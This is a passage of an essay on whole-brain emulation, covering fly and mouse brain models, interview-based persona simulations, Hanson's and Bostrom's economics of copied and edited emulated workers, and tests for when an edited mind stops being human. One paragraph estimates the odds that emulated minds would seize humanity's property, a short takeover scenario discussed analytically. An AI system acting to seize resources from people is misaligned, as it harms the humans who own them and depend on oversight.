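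The new map of the male fly also covers the nerve cord, so future models could replace some of the borrowed controllers with real wiring. Its release prompted many amateur projects. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines several, including a virtual fly that plays a rhythm game. Its creator had trained it so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others. In other projects, people trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome itself. Mineault considers the fly's wiring "beside the point" in these projects.

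Training of this kind can be good engineering. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a fly's connectome as the layout of a network and trained it by reinforcement learning to move a simulated fly. The training found whatever settings worked, whether or not a fly's brain uses them. The result is brain-derived AI, even though it began with the same map that an emulation would.

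### Whose twin is a digital twin?

IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) describes a digital twin as a re-creation of a single brain that can learn and adapt like the original, but researchers often use the term for something much more limited.

The most successful example so far models part of a mouse's brain. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. They trained a network, the "core", on more than 900 minutes of responses from eight of the mice, then kept it fixed. For each new mouse, they fitted only the parts around the core, which account for where the mouse is looking, whether it is running, how wide its pupils are, and how each recorded neuron's activity depends on the core's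 output.

They scored predictions on a scale where 1 is the best score possible given the noise in the recordings. Models with the shared core exceeded 0.65 for every new mouse with less than 30 minutes of recordings, while models trained on a single mouse needed over an hour. The models also predicted responses to drifting stripes, flashing dots and other patterns, although they were trained only on natural videos. To exceed 0.55 for drifting stripes, models with the shared core needed 16 minutes of video from the new mouse, while the single-mouse models again needed more than an hour.

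The model does transfer, but only to other things a mouse might see on a screen. Its correspondence to the brain is poor. Each recorded neuron has its own output, but the core is an ordinary artificial network, no part of which represents a particular cell or synapse. The model does help predict the neurons' anatomical types and connections, which shows that a neuron's responses contain information about its anatomy, not that the model contains the anatomy. As for origin, the core doesn't depend on the new mouse's data and could be used for the next mouse if all of that data were deleted.

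Wang and colleagues point out that researchers can run almost unlimited experiments on a model like this after the brain tissue is gone. A later study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used one to examine properties of neurons from a mouse whose cortex researchers had already sliced and imaged. The model predicts well how some of the mouse's neurons would have responded, but this does not mean that part of the mouse lives on.

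In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to model the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026), the Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, and train an AI model on the data. The scanners will measure blood flow and oxygenation, as well as the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Both kinds of measurement combine the activity of many thousands of neurons, so the data can't show what each neuron does.

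The project has no results yet, but its design already settles two of the criteria. The model will be built from about 100 people's data, and its parts will not correspond to anyone's neurons. The team could perhaps adapt it to one person with a few more hours of scans, much as Wang and colleagues adapted their model to new mice. It might then predict that person's brain responses better than anyone else's, but most of what it had learned would still have come from the other people.

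### Imitating a person from an interview

A language model can imitate a person without any brain data. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer surveys as that person would. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the models matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 85%. Models given only basic demographic facts scored 71% on the same measure. Much of the accuracy therefore didn't depend on the interviews.

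Later work was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) built language-model twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then tested the twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2.

These results are compatible. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a model that predicts everyone will agree is right 80% of the time without using any information about individuals. Correlation measures how well the model predicts differences between people, which is what matters for imitating an individual. Park's models seem to have captured much of what people have in common and a little of how they differ.

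A model given forty years of someone's messages and recordings might do much better. If it never made a mistake about her, even in new situations, one could object that it is pointless to ask whether its parts correspond to her neurons. That objection is partly right, because the correspondence needn't be at the level of neurons. A system could have one part that holds her memory of a funeral and another that holds her fear of dogs, with each affecting the other as it does in her. That might count as an emulation of her mind, if not of her brain. But good imitation alone wouldn't show that the system was organized this way, because a language model could produce a frightened remark about dogs without having those parts. Someone would have to look inside the system and compare what they found with her, and nobody yet knows how to do that for a human mind.

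### Neuromorphic AI may come first

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom worries that research on emulation could produce "neuromorphic" AI, whose design borrows from the brain, before it produces an emulation. This could happen because an emulation is useful as a copy of a person only when nearly everything works, while an AI developer might need just one good idea about how the cortex learns. The resulting system might not have any particular person's values, and its builders might not understand the parts they had copied. Bostrom suspects that neuromorphic AI could be more dangerous than AI designed without copying the brain, which would weaken the case for emulation research as a safety strategy.

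Zanichelli and colleagues favour studying small animals to learn how structure determines function. This would produce general rules that an AI developer could use, so the worry is stronger than it would be if engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. Some people in the field want this to happen. Andregg lists discovering the "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented" as one of three benefits of emulation, alongside medicine and uploading.

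So far the by-products are modest, such as Jin and colleagues' controller for a simulated fly. The most capable AI systems have learned mainly from text and other human-made data, without a brain map. Bostrom was probably right that useful AI would arrive before a human emulation, but emulation research has contributed little to that AI. His argument could still apply to future AI, since brain maps and recordings are improving quickly and AI companies have plenty of money to develop ideas from them.

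### What the line means for case 5

The successors in case 5 fail on origin by definition, since none of them is built from a single person's data. This rules out personal survival even on generous theories of identity, because a mind made from everybody's data doesn't continue anyone's memories or intentions. Theories that let one person branch into several don't help, since here many people would have to merge into one mind that remembers none of their lives.

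Whether the successors belong to the human lineage depends more on correspondence, and case 5 could go either way. In one version, engineers combine many scans into a typical human brain, with human kinds of neurons connected in human ways, and raise the minds that run on it as children. These minds would inherit the mechanisms of human thought, so they seem to meet the earlier requirement of causal descent together with a shared psychology. In the other version, engineers train a large network to predict the recorded brain activity of many people, much as Stanford plans to do, and then develop it into an independent agent. It might talk about its childhood as warmly as the minds in the first version, but its human manner would come from fitting records of human brains, and its inner workings might have nothing in common with ours. If so, the case for calling it a descendant is not much stronger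 than the case for calling a detailed diary one. Chalmers's fading argument also gives little reason to think it conscious, since its parts needn't do what neurons do.

An observer who saw only the successors' behaviour might not be able to distinguish these versions from each other or from the emulations in case 3. The builders' records would be better evidence, because they would show whether engineers had copied brain structure or only trained a network to reproduce its effects.

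What a system is called also matters, because people may act on the name. Suppose a company offers a dying man a digital twin, made by adapting a shared model to 140 hours of his brain scans. His family may find it convincing, and he may believe he is buying a chance to wake up. But nearly all of the product would be the shared model, which the company could keep and adapt for other customers even if it deleted his scans.

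## Why would an economy of emulated workers copy and alter them?

An employer would want emulations not to go on living, as the buyer of a digital twin hopes to, but because an emulation that can do a job is a trained worker stored in a file, and copying the file costs almost nothing. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what would follow in competitive, lightly regulated markets.

### One worker, a million copies

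Training a surgeon takes a decade or more and produces one surgeon. If training an emulated surgeon cost $2 million and her employer then ran a million copies, the training would come to $2 per copy. The main remaining cost would be the hardware, energy and cooling needed to run each copy.

Wages would then fall towards that running cost. Suppose an emulation costs $100 a year to run and programmers earn $1,000. Anyone with a suitable emulation can run another copy and gain $900, so copies keep appearing until the wage is not much above $100. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines Google filling a thousand programming jobs with copies of one brilliant, hard-working programmer. She might hold out for more pay by refusing to be copied, but that wouldn't work if plenty of other scanned people could do the same job. Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned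 people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the running cost.

These are subsistence wages, like those of most people before the industrial era, but an emulation needs no food, and a virtual flat with a sea view needn't cost much more than a virtual cell. The poor would mainly lack time. Hanson expects them to work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. There would be so many of them that total wages would be a larger share of the world's income than they are now.

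If every copy costs about the same to run, an employer has little reason to run a good worker when the best one is available. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, as exceptional as today's Olympic champions and billionaires. They would tend to be clever, conscientious, calm and at their best in the mornings. Choosing whom to copy is enough to change what the population is like, even if nobody edits a mind.

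Hanson thinks the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human brain to a million times faster. One emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would therefore cost about as much as 1,000 running at human speed. The fast one is worth the money when the work is hard to divide, as when a manager has to coordinate many tasks. Hanson takes 1,000 times human speed as typical, so a calendar year would feel like a millennium to a typical emulation.

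An emulation that could no longer compete could retire by running more slowly, which costs less. In Alexander's example, an emulation that costs $100 a year at full speed costs ten cents a year at a thousandth of that speed, and the interest on a $10 bond paying 1% would cover this indefinitely. The retiree would experience about a week for every twenty years that passed, and would depend on the data centre surviving throughout.

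### Workers who last a day

In Hanson's world, short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work. An emulation copies itself at the start of the working day, and the copy does one task, often lasting about an hour of its own time, then ends or retires to a slow speed. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three, presumably in part because an emulation working 12 hours in 24 spends half its running time asleep or at leisure, while a rested copy that exists only to work spends none. The drawback is that the original learns nothing from the copy's work.

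Alexander describes some arrangements that copying would allow. An employer could save an emulated surgeon's state after a good night's sleep, run a copy until it tired, then delete that copy and start another from the saved file, so that she never needed to sleep again. Or an emulation could take a holiday every day while a thousand copies, made each morning, worked for 24 hours and were then shut down. Each copy would remember a life of almost constant holiday and go cheerfully to work.

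Whether ending a spur kills somebody depends on which theory of personal identity is correct. Hanson expects emulations to see it as choosing not to remember part of their own lives, much as a follower of Parfit might see BioDave's lost hour. Alexander points out that whether they are right makes little economic difference. Emulations who regard deletion as death will turn such work down, and copies of those who don't will fill the jobs. The belief that deletion isn't death could become nearly universal because it was profitable, even if it was false.

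### Rich, idle and outnumbered

Biological humans can't compete at these wages, since $100 a year isn't enough to feed a person. In Hanson's account they live on what they own, starting with the land, stocks and patents from which the new economy grew. Even a shrinking share of an economy that doubled every few weeks would soon make them rich. They would live like pensioners at the margin of a society whose business they could no longer follow, which is case 2.

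The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, objects in a critique for Econlib (2016) that it is odd to call biological humans marginal when they would own nearly everything. His slogan for the scenario is "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who expected growing populations to get richer, and Thomas Malthus, who expected them to stay poor. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* quotes the slogan and replies that the real division is between capital and labour. That seems right, because a biological human with no savings would have neither a wage nor a dividend. Case 2 is comfortable only for owners and the people they choose to support.

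The owners might not be safe for long either. Caplan calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over one human year would be around 40%. This assumes about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39. At 1,000 times human speed, a year holds only about 33 generations of thirty years each, which gives 15%. The calculation also treats each generation's risk as independent, although a legal system that had protected its pensioners for twenty generations would probably be fairly stable. Still, a 15% annual chance compounds to about 80% over a decade.

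Hanson answers that humans and emulations might rely on the same courts and banks, so emulations who robbed humans would endanger their own savings. In Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, a later exchange with Caplan, he defends this only as a reasonable hope and says he can offer little beyond the year or two he expects the era to last. If the hope fails and humans die out, case 2 becomes case 3.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

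Editing, like copying, spreads its cost over many workers, because an employer can pay once to find an improvement and then put it in every copy. Hanson expects only "tweaks", small adjustments that leave the mind recognizably human. Nick Bostrom looks further ahead and is more pessimistic. In his paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he considers where competition among uploads would lead if nobody steered it.

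In his first scenario, uploads start by paying specialist modules to do tasks they are slow at, such as arithmetic. They then outsource language and planning, and eventually decisions about their own lives, since a good enough program might pursue their goals better than they can. Some uploads prefer to think for themselves, but they are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted.

Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect human-like bundles of skills to be the most efficient arrangement, though he grants that they might be. Our particular bundle suits a brain that can't swap parts or exchange signals with other brains at high speed. Competition could instead favor vast networks of modules, none of them conscious. Such a society might be more intelligent and intricate than any before it, yet contain nobody whose welfare mattered. Uploads might give up one task after another to something that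 did it better, with no obvious moment at which anyone died.

In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing but work. Humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting take up much of human life, and Bostrom fears that none of them may help an upload compete economically. The most successful way to live might be intense, repetitive labour without a break. Art and humour might not survive even as ways to show off a quick mind, because software can prove its abilities more efficiently, such as by letting an employer run a trial copy.

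Both scenarios require fierce competition for resources, which people in rich countries have largely escaped. Bostrom thinks uploads would bring it back because they could reproduce faster than the economy grew. Raising a human worker takes about two decades, while copying an upload takes only as long as copying a file. If output grows at rate g and the population at rate r, average income at time t is

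income(t) = income(0) × e^((g − r)t),

which falls whenever r is greater than g. If the population doubled daily and the economy monthly, average income would halve about once a day. That couldn't last, because a copy without hardware doesn't run. The fall would stop when the average upload could only just pay for its computer. Restraint by most uploads wouldn't prevent this, because the few who liked making copies would supply the descendants who filled the new hardware. An upload that spent a tenth of its income on music would have that much less to spend on copies.

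Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself. It would control the fitness function, which determines how many copies minds with different traits leave, so it would not have to design people. For example, it could tax kinds of mind that had lost what we value and subsidize those that kept it. One country couldn't do this alone, because less scrupulous countries would outgrow it. The authority would also have to act before the wrong kinds of mind became too powerful to control. The remedy is drastic, and people living under a bad singleton would have nowhere to escape.

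### A five per cent advantage

A small advantage can spread surprisingly fast. Suppose one emulation in 1,000 has an edit that makes its group grow 5% faster per copying cycle than everyone else. After n cycles, the ratio of edited to unedited emulations is

1.05ⁿ / 999.

The groups are equal when 1.05ⁿ = 999, so n = ln 999 / ln 1.05 ≈ 141.6, or 142 whole cycles.

| Cycles | Edited share | Time, with monthly cycles |
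|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | Start |
| 50 | 1.1% | 4 years 2 months |
| 100 | 11.6% | 8 years 4 months |
| 142 | 50.5% | 11 years 10 months |
| 200 | 94.5% | 16 years 8 months |
| 283 | 99.9% | 23 years 7 months |

A government that waited until one emulation in ten had the edit would have less than four years before edited emulations became the majority. With daily cycles, they would grow from their initial share to half in under five months. With a 1% advantage and monthly cycles, that growth would take almost 58 years.

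The unedited emulations need not die out during this time. If hardware is expanding quickly, both groups can grow while the unedited share shrinks. The advantage might also vary by job, since an edit that helps accountants could be useless to nurses.

The 5% advantage would also be easy to cancel in principle. A levy that prevented one in every 21 edited copies would cancel it exactly, because 1.05 × 20/21 = 1. But if a country with 1% of the world's emulations refused to impose the levy, ran only edited workers and could get the hardware, its emulations would outnumber everyone else's after 95 cycles. This is why Bostrom thinks the controls must be global.

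### How far would the edits go?

Hanson expects limited edits because brains are complex and would still be poorly understood. He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, though they might care less about art, sex or having children. A reviewer of his book on the blog Bayesian Investor finds his reasons somewhat plausible. Hanson allows for moderate enhancements, at most a doubling of IQ, before returns diminish, and the reviewer predicts that few skeptics will be convinced.

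Alexander, one of the skeptics, notes that existing drugs can suppress sexual desire or sharpen concentration. Engineers could produce the same effects in one part of an emulated brain, with no body to harm. They could test the changes on thousands of identical copies and restore from backup any that went wrong. An employer could then increase a simulated stimulant whenever a worker's attention drifted. Alexander worries most about employers controlling the brain's reward centre, because a worker controlled this way might never again want to think about anything except the task. He sees almost no interesting difference between such a world and an economy of machines that trade with one another after humans have gone.

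This would be Bostrom's second scenario, and reaching it would not require anyone to redesign the brain. Crude control over motivation would be enough, so the brain's complexity offers less protection than Hanson suggests.

Hanson's timetable also gives reason to doubt that emulated minds could only be tweaked. His era lasts a year or two on the calendar but millennia for its typical inhabitants, who could study emulated brains at full speed. Scientists with a thousand years and perfect access to their subjects would probably learn to make larger changes. Hanson may be right about the first few months of such an economy, and Bostrom about what would happen later.

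### Would employers want slaves?

Caplan thinks Hanson goes wrong before anyone edits anything, over whom employers would copy and how they would treat the copies. His argument in a later post for Econlib goes roughly like this:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them.
2. Biological humans would initially choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in.
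3. The only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know exactly what each worker can do.
4. With emulations they would know. They could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, measure the output, and demand the same from every other copy.
5. Employers would also choose docile people to begin with, so there would be little risk of rebellion and little pressure to treat emulations better later.

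Caplan concludes that most emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He doubts they would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome.

Hanson replies in *The Future of Slavery*, an Overcoming Bias post based on a quick review of the economics of slavery. Even in societies where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority, about a tenth of the population in the Roman Empire. Owners often gave slaves in complex jobs some discretion and a share of their earnings, because threats work better on people rowing a galley than on people who have to use their judgment. Hanson also found little sign that today's employers or past slave buyers put much emphasis on docility. Since the first scans would destroy the brain, the first emulations would come from successful volunteers who didn't expect to wake up as slaves.

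In his book, Hanson adds that subsistence wages would leave a slave-owner little to take. But he also estimates that wages could be up to four times the cost of running an emulation, which would leave an owner considerably more to take.

Caplan's best counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did difficult work quickly under threat of death. They show that people can do complex thinking under terror, but not that terror works better than pay, since physicists in the United States built the first atomic bomb without such threats. Peter McCluskey points out in a comment on Caplan's post that workers running at 1,000 times human speed would experience about three years between daily inspections by their owner. Other emulations would therefore have to supervise them. Caplan's argument also seems to assume two different kinds of worker, because someone chosen for uncomplaining devotion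 shouldn't need the threat of horrible pain.

Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery and a single productive emulation became a slave, copies of it could fill a whole slave sector. Slave-owners would need only one captive, rather than the steady supply they needed in the past.

Caplan describes the first copies as docile, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Even if he is right, people like that already exist, and nobody doubts that they are human. Selection among unedited people can make a population much less varied, but producing minds unlike any human who has lived requires editing.

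### Laws and cheaper machines

All of this requires a market for emulated labour. Hanson accepts that strong global limits on copying could keep wages up, but he thinks enforcing them would require surveillance that is hard to manage. Caplan expects ordinary regulation to slow these changes, and says even zoning could stop the economy doubling every month. This is a good objection to Hanson's growth forecast, but wages could fall even if growth were slow, because employers could add emulated workers for less than it costs to hire people.

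Other kinds of AI could eliminate the market for emulated workers. If an emulation costs $100 to run and a program does the same work for $50, the emulation can't accept a low enough wage to compete, however docile it is. Alexander thinks AI is likely to come first because engineers usually build something new before they can copy the biological version, as they built cars without artificial muscles. Hanson assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrived, which looks much more doubtful now than it did in 2016.

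Cheaper AI would remove the reason to turn emulations into better workers. Emulations would then exist only because someone wanted them to and was willing to pay for the hardware. But Bostrom's first scenario would remain possible, because emulations who tried to stay competitive would have to hand more and more of their thinking to the cheaper AI.

### Karnofsky's digital people

Holden Karnofsky gives a more hopeful picture on his blog, Cold Takes. The "digital people" in his *Digital People FAQ* are essentially emulations. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* borrows several ideas from Hanson, including temporary copies, but its copies finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly and cheaply. Digital people could be free of hunger, disease and unwanted pain, and their software could prevent them from hitting one another. They could also find out how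 to live better. Someone curious about meditation could have a copy try it for several years, and take it up only if the copy liked the results.

Whoever controls a virtual environment could have almost unlimited power over the people in it, so Karnofsky makes enforceable human rights a condition of the good outcome. Without such rights, anyone with a server might steal copies of people and do whatever they liked with the copies. A ruler could program a virtual world to reset itself whenever he was about to lose power, though a better government could use the same technique to prevent dictatorship. Karnofsky concludes that a future with digital people could be "very good or very bad", depending on how it is set up.

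His essay does not explain how the good version would withstand the competition that worries Bostrom. A society that guarantees leisure and a decent retirement has less to spend on new copies than one that doesn't. If that made it grow 5% less than its competitor in each monthly cycle, its share of the population could fall from 99.9% to less than half in under twelve years. The rights would therefore have to apply wherever people could be run, which would require something like Bostrom's single authority, though perhaps with a narrower role. For example, if every server had to give each person it ran the same amount of time off, employers would gain much less by editing out the desire for rest.

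## How much can an emulated mind be edited before it stops being human?

A guaranteed day off would make it less profitable to edit out an emulation's desire for rest, but some emulations might want that edit anyway. People already drink coffee to get through the afternoon, and nobody thinks this makes them less human. Removing the ability to love seems much more serious, though it might be no harder to do.

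### What already happens to human minds

Changing an emulation's running speed is probably the mildest edit. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively claim in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience. Biological humans also slow down with age, and may stop thinking altogether in a coma, without becoming less human. The main drawback of extra speed is social. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a ten-second remark from a biological friend would seem to last nearly three hours.

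Drugs already reduce fatigue and pain, and a few people are born unable to feel pain. These people are plainly human, though they often injure themselves because they feel no pain to make them stop. An emulation in a safe virtual body wouldn't have that problem. Removing grief or shame would be a bigger change, because both are closely connected to caring about other people.

Amnesia is the human counterpart of memory deletion. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed most of his hippocampus on both sides. He could hardly form lasting memories for the remaining 55 years of his life, but nobody concluded that he wasn't human. Some deletions might be useful. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that searches a private computer for crimes, reports whether it found any, and then deletes its memories of everything it saw.

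Military training, religious conversion and parenthood all change what people want and whom they are loyal to. Medicine can do this by accident. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease, which imitate the brain chemical dopamine, have turned cautious patients into compulsive gamblers. A patient's wife may say he is no longer the man she married, but she would still call him human.

People also lose whole faculties. A stroke can take away speech, and damage to one part of an adult's visual cortex can permanently remove colour vision. Doctors can sometimes replace a lost faculty. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve with only 16 to 22 electrodes, yet they let many deaf people follow ordinary speech. Bostrom points out that we don't think a surgeon harms a patient by removing a piece of brain that causes seizures, if the rest then works better. But these patients keep most of their other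 faculties, while an emulation in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario might keep almost none. The closest human case is advanced dementia, and we still consider people with dementia human.

This reassuring record may not carry over to emulations. A man with advanced dementia is still a living human organism, so perhaps his humanity never depended on his mind. An emulation is not an organism, so if it is human at all, it is human because of its mind, and editing that mind could make it no longer human. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many of our moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for digital minds.

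Bostrom and Shulman mention an idea from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that might give an edited emulation a higher moral status than its abilities alone would. Kagan thinks a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher moral status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced the human could easily have produced someone with typical human faculties. The same is true of an emulation whose engineers removed its language, since they could have left it intact. But Kagan's idea is about how much a being matters, not whether it is human, so an edited mind could stop being human and still matter as much as we do.

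### Merged minds

An engineer could also join two emulations. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes possibilities ranging from a limited link that passes knowledge from teacher to student to a full merger with one stream of thought and one store of memories. An economist who merged with a physicist might notice a connection between their subjects that neither would have thought to look for. Merging could also solve problems of trust, because two partners who have become one mind can't break an agreement with each other.

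Sotala and Valpola compare merging two minds to a split-brain operation in reverse. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200–250 million fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Sotala and Valpola believe this leaves two conscious minds in one head, though some researchers disagree. If they are right, adding millions of connections between two brains should turn two minds into one. This would be hard with living tissue, but if both brains are emulated on the same computer, connecting a neuron in one to a neuron in the other might be no different from connecting two neurons in the same brain. The two brains would probably still need time to learn what each other's signals meant.

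Sotala and Valpola call the merged mind "Albob". He remembers both lives and may well feel that he is both men. This raises the reverse of the logical problem posed by two uploads of the same person. If Albert is Albob and Bob is Albob, then Albert is Bob, which he never was. Some theories therefore imply that Albob is a new person and that Albert and Bob are both gone. Sotala and Valpola ask whether a forced merger would be murder. Albert's consent doesn't determine whether he survives, because the merger has the same result either way, but it does affect whether anyone has wronged him.

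Human life has no exact parallel to merging two minds. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue between their brains, and their family reports that each can sense some of what the other sees, but people still treat them as two individuals. In dissociative identity disorder, it isn't clear whether a contract that one personality signs should bind the others. The same question would arise if Albob signed a contract and then split back into Albert and Bob.

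A merger of two people might still produce something like a person. Sotala and Valpola suggest that with larger mergers, minds might come to trade memories as freely as bacteria trade genes, until it made more sense to talk about the goals of groups of minds than about individuals. They also note that minds indifferent to their own identity could have a competitive advantage because they would be more willing to merge. Such a society might draw all its memories from human lives even though none of its members lived anything like a human life.

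### Four tests

One way to judge an edited mind is by its continuity with the scanned person, meaning how many of that person's memories, intentions and character traits it keeps. This test is about a particular individual, so a mind can fail it completely and still be human, just as a stranger would.

Another test is whether the mind has enough of the typical human capacities, such as language, planning, affection and a sense of fairness. One objection comes from David Hull, who held that no trait can define a species and therefore denied that there is any such thing as human nature.

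Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, replies that at least one useful notion of human nature is compatible with evolutionary biology. On his account, human nature is the set of traits that humans tend to have because of how our species evolved, which allows for exceptions. Other philosophers treat human nature as a cluster of traits, none of which is necessary, and some versions of this view focus on how traits are related rather than on which ones are present. Anger, for example, has typical causes and consequences. An emulation that got angry only when somebody interrupted its work would still be capable of anger, but not in the usual human pattern.

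These accounts describe what humans are typically like, not who counts as human. A woman born unable to feel pain is just as human as her sister. *Sceptical Reflections on Human Nature* argues that philosophers can make the concept fit evolution only by accepting drawbacks. One drawback for our purposes is that a cluster has no natural cut-off, so we can use it to rank edits from slight to drastic but not to identify which one ends a mind's humanity. Hull's objection matters less here than in biology, because an emulation isn't part of the biological species anyway. We only have to judge how closely it resembles us, and a cluster is well suited to that.

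A third approach is to check whether the edited mind keeps what makes a human life valuable. Love, art and friendship, which Bostrom fears competition would eliminate, are obvious candidates, but people will disagree about the full list. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would leave everything else off it and accept an edit that made the mind enjoy drudgery.

Finally, we can ask the mind itself, before and after the edit. We need both answers because the edit can change the standards the mind uses to judge it.

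| Edit | Continuity | Human capacities | Value | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running 1,000 times faster | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept, but friendships across speeds suffer | Likely before and after |
| No fatigue or physical pain | Kept | Mostly kept | Kept, perhaps improved | Likely before and after |
| One day's memories deleted | Almost all kept | Kept | Kept | Likely, though afterwards the mind can't tell what it lost |
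| All personal memories deleted | Mostly lost | Kept | Old relationships lost, new ones possible | Usually refused before; no basis for comparison after |
| Complete devotion to an employer | Memories kept, character changed | Mostly kept | Mostly lost | Usually refused before, almost certain after |
| Language and decisions outsourced | Fades with each step | Lost | Lost if nobody conscious remains | Easy to obtain at each step; perhaps nobody to ask at the end |
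| Full merger of two minds | Disputed | Kept | Kept, perhaps enriched | Needs two people to agree before; Albob probably approves after |

The tests mostly agree about speed, pain and short deletions. They disagree most about devotion to work.

### The contented accountant

Suppose an emulated accountant loves her sister, plays the cello badly and finds her job dull. Her employer adjusts her brain's reward system so that balancing accounts feels better than anything else. She keeps all her memories and could still play the cello if someone told her to. She stops calling her sister because she no longer wants to. When her employer asks how she is, she truthfully replies that she has never been happier.

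By a simple count of memories and skills, the edited woman is almost exactly the person she was, and she still has nearly all the typical human capacities. But most of what made her life valuable is gone, unless only pleasure matters. She would have refused the edit beforehand, but now she wouldn't agree to reverse it.

*Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions about such minds, considers a future in which sophisticated conscious beings serve humans as "willing thralls". It notes that some would see this as a moral tragedy even if the servants consented enthusiastically. Bostrom and Shulman also think informed consent isn't a reliable protection when someone has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into an enormous underclass.

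Bostrom and Shulman say that giving a digital mind specific motivations is not generally wrong, but that a mind able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it. They also say we should avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. The rule about misery doesn't help the accountant, who isn't miserable. The clearest complaint on her behalf is that someone else changed her for profit and that she would have said no.

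That complaint disappears if she asked for the edit, perhaps because she had to do the work anyway and preferred to enjoy it. She then endorses the edit before and after, and only the value test counts against it. A monk also gives up marriage, property and most of his old friendships for a single purpose, and hardly anyone thinks he is less human for it. But a monk can doubt his choice, miss the life he left and return to it, while the accountant's edit has removed the wish that would lead her back. Losing that freedom seems worse to me than the narrowness of her life.

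Even so, she is better described as a human being who hasn't noticed that something terrible has happened to her than as "not human." A population of people like her could preserve human minds but lose most of what made them worth preserving.

### Whose approval counts?

The accountant illustrates a danger that Bostrom and Shulman describe in general terms. Users may fail to foresee the drawbacks of changing their motives, and the new motives may then make them unwilling to change back. Employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends and family could press people to accept such changes, and governments could impose them to secure loyalty.

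As one safeguard, they propose letting earlier saved states of a digital mind approve or veto later edits after observing their effects. The accountant's employer would have to save her before the edit, run the edited version for, say, a month, then wake the saved version and show her the results. She would see that her later self was cheerful, worked constantly and never rang her sister. This is better than ordinary consent because she would be judging the edit's actual effects rather than a forecast of them.

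The procedure is harder to apply to a long series of edits. If each version judges only the next one, every small change may pass even though the first version would have hated the final result. If the original has a permanent veto, her descendants can never outgrow her mistakes. Most people born in 1700 would probably have vetoed an edit that led their descendants to accept equal rights for women. An employer could also pick an unusually docile person to scan, whose saved state would approve of nearly anything. Bostrom and Shulman recommend avoiding permanent choices early on, particularly changes that might remove the will to reverse them, which seems wise whoever holds the veto.

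*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* finds some of the original paper's proposals too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as though they adapted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world it doesn't fit. The criticism has some force about consent, which normally involves one person who decides and then lives with the result, but copies of the same mind could give different answers. Still, emulations would start out very similar to human beings, so human rights are a more natural starting point for them than for other digital minds.

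The philosopher Russell Blackford, in *Destiny and Desire* (2021), thinks we may have to judge changes to ourselves by our present desires and values, since we can't yet hold the values we would have afterwards. This still leaves room for change, because our present outlook includes some openness to it. People who decide to become parents, for instance, usually expect their priorities to shift and don't mind. Blackford doubts that this openness extends to radical changes to human nature, and he sees some reason to proceed incrementally.

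### Fourteen small edits

Proceeding in increments can still take a mind a long way. Suppose each version of an emulation keeps 95% of the traits and memories of the version before it, and that the edits fall at random. The share of the original that remains after n edits is

0.95ⁿ.

If each edit to an emulated mind preserves 95% of its remaining direct psychological connections to the original, about 51% remain after 13 edits and 49%, less than half, after 14. Version 14 is still psychologically continuous with the original because each version closely resembles the one before it, but its direct connections to the original are much weaker.

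The result depends heavily on the edits being random. If every edit replaces the same 5%, as when an employer keeps updating one set of work skills, the other 95% never changes. If each edit instead replaces a 5% that no earlier edit has touched, none of the original is left after 20 edits.

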